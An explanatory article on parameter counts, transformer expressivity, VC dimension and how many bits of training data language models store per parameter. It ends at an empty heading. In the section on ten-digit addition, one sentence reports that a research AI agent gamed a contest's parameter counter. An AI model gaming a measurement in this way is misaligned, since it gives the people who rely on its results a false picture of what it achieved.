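# Parameter count and the range of behaviour a neural network can represent

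## Parameters, functions and what it means to represent a behaviour

The parameter count of a neural network is the number of adjustable values it contains. A network performs many multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and the parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are close to what the developers want, and after that they stay fixed. The parameters and the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, then determine what the network does with an input. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The largest models whose developers publish a figure now have between one and three trillion. A network with more parameters can represent more complex behaviour, but how much more depends on several other factors.

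A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. The formula y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and each choice of their values gives one function. The function class of an architecture is the set of all functions it can compute as its parameters vary. For y = ax + b, the class is all straight lines except vertical ones. An architecture can represent, or express, a function if some setting of its parameters computes that function, so y = ax + b can represent y = 3x − 1 but not y = x². The formula y = ax² + b also has two parameters, but it can represent y = x² and not y = 3x − 1, so the number of parameters alone does not determine the function class.

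A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software running the model usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. But the calculation of the probabilities is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Here, a model's behaviour means this deterministic function from text to probabilities, which the software applies again for each new token.

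### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Suppose a transformer is given the text "58+67=", with each character as one token. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This step is called the embedding, and d is the model's width. The model then adds a second vector to each, which depends only on the token's position, so that it can distinguish 58 from 85.

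Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at every position by three parameter matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of positions, it multiplies the query at one by the key at the other, entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these to take a weighted sum of the values. A fourth matrix converts the result back to d numbers, which the layer adds to the existing vector. At the equals sign, large weights on the 8 and the 7 would bring both final digits together in one vector. Each layer runs several of these mechanisms, called attention heads, in parallel. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

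The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers. Setting the negative entries to zero is essential because without it the two multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. In the example, the feed-forward part could turn an 8 and a 7 into a 5 and a carry.

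After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so the answer 125 takes three passes. Before it answers, a model may also generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate text such as "8+7=15, carry 1" that it then uses as input.

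### Counting the parameters

The shapes of the matrices give the count. The heads in a layer usually divide the width among themselves, so that the query matrices of all the heads together have d × d entries. The same goes for the key, value and output matrices, which makes 4d² for attention. The longer list in the feed-forward part is usually four times the width, so its two matrices have 4d² entries each, or 8d² together. A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and a model with L layers has

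parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

The number of layers, L, is the model's depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its layers contain about 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion, parameters. The embedding table, with some 50,000 tokens, adds 0.6 billion, which is most of the difference from the official total of 175 billion.

The vocabulary takes a much larger share of the parameters in small models. The 12-layer transformer in *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) has about 163 million parameters. The formula accounts for 85 million of them at the model's width of 768. Two tables of 39 million parameters each, one for the embedding and one for the output, make up nearly all the rest. Developers often use a single table for both, which would reduce this model to about 124 million parameters.

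The formula also means that a developer can divide the same number of parameters between depth and width in different ways. A network with 384 layers and a width of 6,144 has as many parameters in its layers as GPT-3, and so does one with 24 layers and a width of 24,576. The deeper network applies 16 times as many layers in sequence, but the wider one uses four times as many numbers to represent each token. Reusing parameters can also add depth without increasing the count. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that does research, one of the agent's designs for a small language model runs four blocks of parameters twice, which gives it eight layers with the parameters of four.

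A parameter count also leaves out precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter or intermediate value. In theory, a single number with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. Kolaitis and Sengupta remark that unlimited precision can make transformers significantly more expressive, and that the field widely regards the assumption as unrealistic. Real models use few bits. The large Chinese model described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a four-bit format for most of its parameters, which allows at most sixteen different values.

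### Four claims about one task

People who argue from parameter counts often conflate four claims: that a network can represent a behaviour, that its parameters can store the information the behaviour needs, that one forward pass has enough steps to compute it, and that training produces it. When the task is adding two ten-digit numbers, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Writing down parameters that correctly add ten-digit numbers is enough to show that a transformer can represent ten-digit addition. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that can do this. One category is for weights that people or programs set by hand, and he describes these entries as constructive proofs, valid whether or not training would find the same weights. One of them, *TinyAdder*, has two layers and 36 parameters.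 In October 2026 the agent in *Infinity Machine* designed a network with a single attention layer and 5 parameters, in a run that took eight minutes and cost about a dollar. The network got all 10,010 of the contest's test sums right.

These tiny counts depend on how parameters are counted. *TinyAdder* counts a value once, however many places in the matrices it fills, and counts a direct copy from one place to another as zero. Much of the knowledge of addition is built into the structure that the designer chose, such as a positional signal in the 5-parameter network that repeats every eleven places. In its next session, the agent in *Infinity Machine* gamed the parameter counter. Even so, these networks prove that a very small transformer can represent addition. The best-known general existence theorem is the universal approximation theorem of 1989, which says that a large enough network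 can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, cites it as the mathematical assurance behind neural networks. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameter values exist but gives no method for finding them.

How much a network's parameters must store to add two ten-digit numbers depends on the method it uses. There are 10²⁰ pairs of such numbers, if shorter numbers with leading zeros are included, and each sum takes about 35 bits to write down. A lookup table, which lists the output for every input, would therefore need about 3.5 × 10²¹ bits. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each has about 4.5 × 10¹³ bits, tens of millions of times too few, so even a model this large cannot be using a lookup table if it adds correctly across the whole range. The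 schoolbook method needs only about a thousand bits, enough to store the result for each of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

The same contrast underlies the terms memorisation and generalisation. Memorisation is information that a network keeps about particular training examples, while generalisation relies on information about the process that produced them. A network trained on a million sums could store those sums, or it could learn a procedure that also works on others. Testing it on new sums shows which it has done. Memorisation and generalisation are harder to distinguish with ordinary text, and researchers use several definitions. Under one reported by Gan and colleagues, a passage is memorised if a prompt much shorter than the passage makes the model reproduce it.

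The number of steps a network can carry out also limits what it can compute. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry travels through every column, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the input. The schoolbook method takes the columns one at a time, and a network that follows it within a single forward pass needs layers for each column. A 96-layer model would run out of layers on thousand-digit numbers. Faster methods work out the carries in parallel, as the circuits in a processor do, so the limit depends on the algorithm as well as the depth. The 5-parameter network avoids this limit by writing out the answer and taking each digit back in as input, and it can carry only because of this feedback. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the general result that a transformer with a chain of thought is strictly more powerful than one without, with the parameters unchanged.

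Only experiments can show whether training finds such a solution. Before the contest began, Papailiopoulos had asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could that gets at least 99% of ten-digit sums right. Codex needed 1,644 parameters and Claude Code 6,080. These figures suggest that training needs more parameters than the 36 or 5 of the hand-built designs, but they exaggerate the gap, because contestants have since trained much smaller networks and because a hand-built design gets its wiring from someone who already knows how to add. Training can also arrive at a method that nobody specified. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024) took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to add and found that it calculated each digit in a separate parallel stream, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

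### Published model sizes

The simple formula does not apply to the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they are mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Because the router selects experts separately for each token, a long answer can use many more parameters than any single pass does.

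| Model | Presented | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

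The totals come from the developers. DeepSeek (2026) gives the total and active counts for V4-Pro in its model card, and the French company Mistral gives the total for Large 4, whose weights it released in October. Franzen (2026) reported the active count for Large 4 in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, announced the total for K3 on its Kimi site. It has since trained the same model further and released it as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it places in the "3T-class". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their leading models, so outside figures are estimates.

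Kimi K3 shows how much measures of size can differ. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so it is slightly shallower than GPT-3 and much narrower. By the formula, an ordinary transformer of that shape would have about 57 billion parameters. Nearly all of K3's other parameters are in its experts, of which there are 896 in each of 92 layers. If every expert consists of three matrices, as is common in current designs, the dimensions on the card imply that the experts alone have about 2.7 trillion parameters. K3 thus has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer for each token than GPT-3 does.

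*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash does worse than the larger V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to V4-Flash's smaller size. V4-Flash achieves comparable results on reasoning tests when it is allowed a longer chain of thought, but it still trails on the hardest tasks that require it to act as an agent. The models differ in both active and total parameters, so the comparison does not show which count is responsible for the differences in performance.

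Researchers disagree about what training puts into a language model's parameters. Some hold that the model is essentially a compressed summary of its training text, whose pieces it recombines. Others hold that it has learned procedures that compute answers found nowhere in that text. A parameter count can rule out some versions of either view, but it is hard to determine which ones.

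## How many functions a given number of parameters can express

A network with N parameters of b bits each has bN bits of parameters in total, which gives 2^(bN) possible settings. Each setting gives one function, so the network can represent at most 2^(bN) functions.

The number of possible functions grows much faster. A yes/no function of two bits has four possible inputs and outputs yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. For five bits there are about 4.3 billion, and for k bits there are 2^(2^k). A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so they have 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings. An input of 44 bits has 2⁴⁴ possible values, or about 1.76 × 10¹³, so it has about 2^(1.76 × 10¹³) yes/no functions. That is more than the number of parameter settings, so no architecture of this size can represent all of them.

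With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a three-token text takes 51 bits, which is already more than 44. A lookup table with one yes or no for every three-token text would need 2⁵¹ bits, about 140 times as many as the trillion parameters have. A table for two-token texts would need only about 17 billion bits, so the counting argument doesn't rule out any yes-or-no function of two-token texts. A table for whole conversations would be far larger than the three-token table.

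Nearly all the functions that such a network cannot represent are patternless. A function made by tossing a coin for every three-token text almost certainly has no description shorter than the full list of results. The functions people want from a language model have far shorter descriptions. Ten-digit addition, for example, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, but a transformer with five parameters can represent it. Counting can therefore prove that the network cannot represent some functions, but not that any particular useful function is one of them.

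The remaining functions are still too many to list. The number of settings, 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³, has about 4.8 trillion decimal digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Some settings give the same function, but this hardly reduces the total. For example, the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward part (the entries of its longer vector) can change places without changing the output if their weights move with them. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each of its 96 layers, and specifying one of their possible orderings takes about 67 million bits, compared with 2.8 trillion bits for its parameters at 16 bits each.

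The same limit applies to computer programs, since there are at most 2^(bN) programs of bN bits. A network's architecture and parameters completely describe what it computes, so the behaviour of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits can be described in at most two terabytes. Its behaviour can be much simpler. For example, if every parameter were zero, the model would give all tokens the same probability whatever the text.

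### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem is consistent with this limit because it lets the network's size depend on the function and the permitted error, ε. A network with a single layer of neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range to within ε if the layer is large enough. The theorem does not establish which functions a network of a fixed size can approximate.

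Other results give a sufficient network size. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, cite one by Yarotsky for functions of d variables with n continuous derivatives. A network can approximate any such function to within an error of ε using about (1/ε)^(d/n) parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two derivatives, halving the error doubles this number for functions of two variables and multiplies it by 1,024 for functions of twenty.

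Yun and colleagues proved a version of the universal approximation theorem for transformers in 2019. As Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) explain in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, the proof divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes, replaces the target function with one that is constant on each cube, and constructs a transformer that produces these constant values. This is close to building a lookup table, and the required size grows just as quickly. Three tokens with four numbers each, and ten intervals for each number, already give 10¹² cubes. Abbasi and Hooshmand call the result "existential and resource heavy". They also report that transformers which represent position only through the distances between tokens, added inside the softmax, cannot approximate certain continuous functions, however large the transformers are.

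Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré prove in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (September 2026) that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward part can approximate a target function on inputs of every length, using the same parameters throughout. The width it needs depends on the target function and the required accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the inputs behave like ever finer samples of a continuous signal. Furuya and colleagues found this pattern in physical measurements but not in the vectors that represent text tokens, so the theorem has little direct bearing on language models. They describe their results as "expressivity guarantees, not guarantees of learning".

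### VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the standard measure of how much a network of fixed size can express. A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. To apply this to a language model, one can count its answer as yes when "yes" is more probable than "no" as the next token.

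A simple example is a straight line in a plane that labels points on one side yes and points on the other side no. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can produce each of them. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. At the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and the condition for a yes, ax + by + c > 0, also has three parameters. In k dimensions both numbers are k + 1. A lecture slide from the University of Toronto calls this agreement "just a coincidence", and the two numbers do not match for neural networks.

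Bartlett and colleagues studied networks whose neurons apply a function made of straight pieces, such as the one in the feed-forward part of a transformer that sets negative numbers to zero. With W parameters and L layers, the largest VC dimension that such a network can have lies between two bounds:

c × W × L × log(W/L) ≤ largest VC dimension ≤ C × W × L × log W

Here c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. Real networks have far fewer layers than parameters, so the two logarithms are nearly equal and the bounds differ only by a constant factor. The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of parameters, and it grows with depth even when the parameter count stays the same.

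The proof of the lower bound shows why depth matters. Each input is a pair (j, i), and the network has to give every pair an arbitrary label. For each j, it has one parameter between 0 and 1 whose i-th binary digit is the label of (j, i). The first layer selects the parameter for j, and the remaining layers read its digits from the front. If the number is at least one half, its first digit is 1. The network then removes that digit and doubles the remainder to bring the next digit to the front. Each digit takes five layers, so a deeper network can read more digits of every parameter. With 83 layers and 1,000,514 parameters, it can read 16 digits from each of a million parameters and so shatter a set of 16 million inputs. Reading several digits at once makes the construction more efficient and produces the logarithm in the bound.

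The position of the parameters in the network also matters. A parameter close to the input has many layers after it that can extract its digits, while one close to the output has few, so the upper bound that Bartlett and colleagues prove is lower for networks with most of their parameters near the output. Depth does not help if every neuron can output only 0 or 1, because such a neuron cannot pass the remaining digits to the next layer. The VC dimension of these networks grows as W log W regardless of the number of layers.

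This use of depth requires sufficiently precise parameters. A network with W parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bW) functions. Shattering a set of m inputs takes 2^m different functions, so the VC dimension is at most bW. The network that shatters 16 million inputs with about a million parameters comes very close to this limit at 16 bits per parameter. By the same construction, a network with 93 layers and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could shatter a set with about 400 inputs per parameter, but most of its parameters would need 432 bits. With 16-bit parameters, it could shatter at most 16 inputs per parameter. Real models have low precision and many layers, so the number of bits is the tighter limit on their VC dimension.

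The bound for transformers is similar. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, show that the VC dimension grows at most as L × W × log(TW), where T is the length of the input, and that some transformers nearly reach this bound. They assume exact arithmetic and hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. To prove the upper bound, they fix all the discrete choices in the network, such as which numbers are negative and which position has the higher score in each comparison. The output is then a polynomial in the parameters, and a classical theorem limits how many yes/no patterns such polynomials can produce.

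Input length has little effect because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. With a trillion parameters, lengthening the input from a thousand tokens to a million raises the bound by about a fifth. The small increase is real. In the construction for the lower bound, the input contains a list of possible label patterns, and each attention step selects one. A list of T patterns can include every combination of about log₂ T labels, so a longer input lets each step supply more labels.

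In statistics, the VC dimension is useful mainly for what it implies about learning. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if a class of functions has a finite VC dimension, then with enough training examples it is very likely that every function in the class has about the same error on those examples as on new ones. The classes for modern networks are so large that this guarantee sets no useful limit on the error, even though many of these networks do well on new examples. They also warn against equating the simplicity of a class with the simplicity of a single function. The bounds above describe the whole class of functions an architecture could compute, and a trained network may be a simple function from that class.

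### One parameter that can fit anything

A rule with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension, so the number of parameters does not measure complexity. One example outputs yes when sin(αx) is zero or positive and no when it is negative, where α is the parameter. The proof in *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, uses the points 2π/10, 2π/100, 2π/1000 and so on, and constructs α from the labels they should receive.

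Suppose the first three points should be labelled no, yes and no. The value α = 505.5 achieves this, because αx is then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and the sine is negative, positive and negative. The labels are stored in the digits of 2α, which is 1011. From right to left, the digits are a 1 that is always there, then 1 for no, 0 for yes and 1 for no. A million points would need a number with up to a million and one digits.

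A class has infinite VC dimension if, for every size, some set of that many points can be labelled in every possible way. Other sets of the same size may not allow this, so the class need not contain every function. For example, no value of α gives the labels no, no, yes, no to four points at x, 2x, 3x and 4x.

Laurent Boué, a researcher at SAP, extended the idea from labels to whole datasets. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives the formula

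f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

In this formula, x is the position of a value in the dataset and τ is the number of bits of accuracy for each value. Boué chooses values of α that make the same formula produce outlines of animals, small colour photographs and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

In a simpler version, the dataset consists of the binary numbers 0.101 and 0.011. Joining their digits gives 0.101011, which is close to the first value. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so doubling three times and dropping the whole part leaves 0.011, the second value. The formula with the sine does the same thing smoothly, by doubling an angle.

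Encoding the dataset in α does not make it smaller. A thousand values at 8 bits each need 8,000 bits, so α must have about 2,400 correct decimal digits, far more than an ordinary computer number can hold. Boué notes that the method involves no compression or learning. Past the end of the dataset, the formula returns whatever digits are left and cannot predict a continuation. One could pack a trillion-parameter language model into a single number in the same way, but that number would need 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of capacity unless the precision is also known.

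### Memorising with few parameters

Transformers can also make use of parameters stored with many bits. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to memorise N sequences with arbitrary labels. The proof assumes that the vectors for different tokens are at least a minimum distance apart. The length of the sequences has almost no effect on the number of parameters needed.

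Their transformer first turns each of the N sequences into a single number, using one attention layer that only takes an average. The feed-forward layers divide these numbers into about √N groups. Each group has a parameter whose digits store the labels of its roughly √N sequences, and further layers extract the right label. To memorise a trillion sequences with yes/no labels, the network needs about a million parameters of about a million bits each. It is also only 14 numbers wide and around a million layers deep, whereas real language models are much wider and have far fewer layers.

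A network needs about N bits in total across its parameters to memorise any binary labelling of N sequences. It can't use fewer than N bits, because there are 2^N possible labellings. Kajitsuka and Sato show that higher precision can reduce the number of parameters needed. With N^ε bits per parameter, where ε is between 0 and ½, about N^(1−ε) parameters are enough. If the precision stays fixed, as it does in practice, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of sequences.

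This exchange has limits even with unlimited precision. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that memorising every labelling of N inputs takes at least about √N parameters. This fits the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, which grow roughly with W × L for a network with W parameters and L layers, because L can be at most about W and the product is then about W². Sontag proved earlier that at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are needed if the inputs can be arbitrarily close together. All these results concern what a network can store with some choice of parameters, and only measurement can show how much it stores after training.

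### Transformers with unlimited precision

Without a limit on precision, the cap of bW no longer applies, and the sine example raises the possibility that a transformer of fixed size could also have an infinite VC dimension. Yang and colleagues avoided this case by using hard attention, because softmax involves exponentials, which are much harder to analyse. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer with ordinary softmax attention and any number of layers grows no faster than n⁴, where n is the number of input tokens.

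The proof works because the exponentials and other operations in a transformer do not oscillate as a sine wave does. A sine wave crosses zero infinitely often, so a single parameter can keep switching the answer between yes and no. Without oscillation, only a limited number of separate regions of parameter values can give the same answer. Attention needs an exponential for every pair of positions, or about n² in total, and the bound on the number of regions contains the square of that total. The true growth may well be slower than n⁴, since the examples Dooley and colleagues construct only show that it can be proportional to n.

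Because of this bound, there are functions that no transformer of fixed size can express for all input lengths. Dooley and colleagues consider symmetric functions, which depend only on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order, such as whether a text contains more a's than b's. With six symbols and a length of 100, there are 96,560,646 combinations of counts, and a symmetric function can give each combination its own label. The number of combinations, and with it the VC dimension of the class of symmetric functions, grows roughly as n⁵/120. For long enough inputs, this exceeds any fixed multiple of n⁴, so some symmetric functions over six symbols cannot be expressed by any transformer of fixed size, even if its parameters change with the length, provided that their number does not.

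The argument proves that such functions exist without identifying one, and the functions may not be computable by any program. It also does not establish how long the inputs must be before a transformer of a given size fails. The result shows that a fixed transformer cannot compute everything even with unlimited precision, but it does not identify a task that current language models cannot do.

With unlimited precision, however, a one-layer transformer can decide a language that no program can decide for every string. Dooley and colleagues define this language, meaning a set of strings, using Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is the probability that a certain universal computer eventually stops when it runs a random program. Ω is a definite number between 0 and 1, but no program can keep producing its digits indefinitely. The language contains every string of zeros and ones whose share of ones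 is smaller than Ω. The transformer's attention gives all positions equal weight, which yields the share of ones, and its feed-forward part subtracts that share from Ω and checks whether the result is positive.

The answer is already in one of the transformer's parameters, which contains all the infinitely many digits of Ω, so the transformer does not calculate anything that a computer cannot. Nobody could write this parameter down, and no training procedure that runs on a computer could calculate it. For strings up to any fixed length, finitely many digits are enough, and an ordinary program that had those digits could give the same answers.

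Comparing a number with Ω is also an unusually easy way to use infinitely many digits, because the answer changes only once as the share of ones increases. Reading a particular binary digit is harder, because as a number increases from 0 to 1, its first digit changes once, its second three times and its k-th 2^k − 1 times. Dooley and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer cannot switch its answer often enough to read digits whose position grows faster than n⁴. Their proof does not cover the rounding that all real computers do, which could in principle produce extra switches. They consider it unlikely that language models rely on such switches, because developers routinely reduce the precision of a model's parameters after training without a catastrophic loss of accuracy.

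## How much information each parameter stores

A network with 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 bits of information per parameter. Trained language models hold much less, about 2 to 4 bits in the main experiments. A network's knowledge capacity is the most information it can hold about its training data. To measure it, researchers train models on text whose information content they know exactly, then use the models' predictions to calculate how much of that information is in the parameters.

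The calculation relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token the probability p, a method called arithmetic coding can record that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Suppose a training text gives the birth month of an invented person. Without that text, a model can do no better than give each month a probability of 1/12, so recording the right month takes 3.6 bits. If training raises that month's probability to 1/2, recording it takes one bit. The parameters must store the other 2.6 bits, because the month was random and could not be inferred from anything else.

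### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. They turned these attributes into short biographies with sentence templates, and in their main dataset the wording and order changed each time a biography appeared. A birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which applies the same test to transformers that run their layers several times, puts the total at about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. A model's capacity is the number of bits it has stored divided by its number of parameters, so a model with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits has a capacity of 2.2 bits per parameter.

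GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of depths, widths and datasets, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances they stored about 1 bit per parameter, so storing the rarer facts took about twice as many parameters. A fact can appear many times in one pass through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times.

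The models stored more than the wording of the biographies. With some fine-tuning, they could answer questions about a person's birthday and compare two people's birthdays.

The architecture made little difference when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Even transformers without the feed-forward part stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At 100 appearances, the Llama and Mistral designs stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to their more elaborate feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, although it used 8.8% of them for each token. Storage therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters, not the number used for each token.

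The rest of the training data had a much larger effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each biography appeared 100 times in training. Putting a special token before every biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of a page could serve the same purpose, since a model can learn which sites are rich in facts without anyone labelling them.

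Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter, could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. The prediction assumes that every fact appears often enough in the training data and that junk text does not reduce how much the model stores, and ordinary web data meets neither condition.

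### Random strings

Measuring how much ordinary text a model has memorised is harder, because the model can predict a passage well without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that gives this answer a high probability may have stored the digits or may be able to calculate them.

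Their solution is to compare the trained model with a reference model that approximates the process behind the data. For ordinary text, this can be a larger model trained on much more of the same kind of text. They define the unintended memorisation of a passage as the code length that the trained model saves:

memorised bits = code length with the reference model alone − code length with the better of the two models

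If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits. If the trained model needs 250, it has memorised none. A reference model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ already encodes the answer in a few bits, so the trained model can have memorised only a few bits of it.

Morris and colleagues ruled out generalisation by using random strings as training data. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and did not help to predict any other string. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but with larger sets the total number of memorised bits stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25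 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings.

The amount of information a trained network stores is a lower bound on what its parameters could hold, because training may not find the best setting. The network that Bartlett and colleagues constructed by hand stores nearly 16 bits in each 16-bit parameter, though it needs an unusual architecture to read them.

Neither experiment isolates why one gives 2 bits and the other 3.6, but two differences between them would favour the higher figure. Every token in a random string counts towards the total, whereas only the names and attributes in a biography do, even though the model also has to write English sentences and connect each attribute to a name however the text words it. Each random string also appeared far more often in training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so each string in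 a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times.

The length of training affects the result. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and found 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is the better guide to how many usable facts a model can store, and 3.6 is the better guide to its raw storage.

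At these rates, a trillion parameters would store 250 to 450 gigabytes. That is a long extrapolation, since the biography models had under a billion parameters and the largest random-string model had about 20 million.

### The effect of precision

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones, and the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. It would have doubled if training used every bit for storage, so most of the extra bits did not store training data.

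Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of their trained models to 8 bits and found no loss of capacity, even in models that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Capacity fell because the rounding disturbed values that training had set more precisely, even though a 4-bit parameter has room for 2 bits of knowledge.

Training at low precision from the start can also reduce how much a model stores. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters on synthetic biographies and compared each with a 16-bit model of the same size. The 8-bit models had between 75% and 98% of the 16-bit model's capacity. Models in which most parameters could take only three values had 36% at the smallest size and 6% at the largest.

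A three-valued parameter can hold at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, but this limit did not constrain the larger models, which had stored much more information earlier in training and then lost it. They began losing it when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had stayed in a certain range for too long. The learning rate usually falls gradually during training. Keeping it high until the last tenth of training raised the capacity of the largest three-valued models by a factor of 4.3.

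The measured loss also exaggerates how much the models forgot. In the collapsed models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined token by token, only predictions of the birth month had become worse. The models had never learned the months, and their predictions of them fell below chance. The capacity formula adds up the prediction errors for all six attributes, so these bad predictions cancelled out much of what the models had stored about the other five.

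### When the capacity is full

Morris and colleagues also trained models on 64-token passages of web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorised more as the number of passages grew, until they reached capacity. With still more passages, memorisation declined and the models began to generalise. This change came at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on model size.

Performance on new text became worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the training set exceeded it. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and what passages have in common also applies to new text. Large language models train on far more text than their parameters could hold, which puts them well beyond this point.

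Memorisation is hard to recognise from a model's output alone. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on, so Morris and colleagues attribute all of those completions to generalisation.

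A formula fitted to small models predicts how well someone can tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sizes of training set, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Because the formula uses the estimated capacity, the match is indirect evidence that the estimate also holds for larger models.

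### Small additions to a trained model

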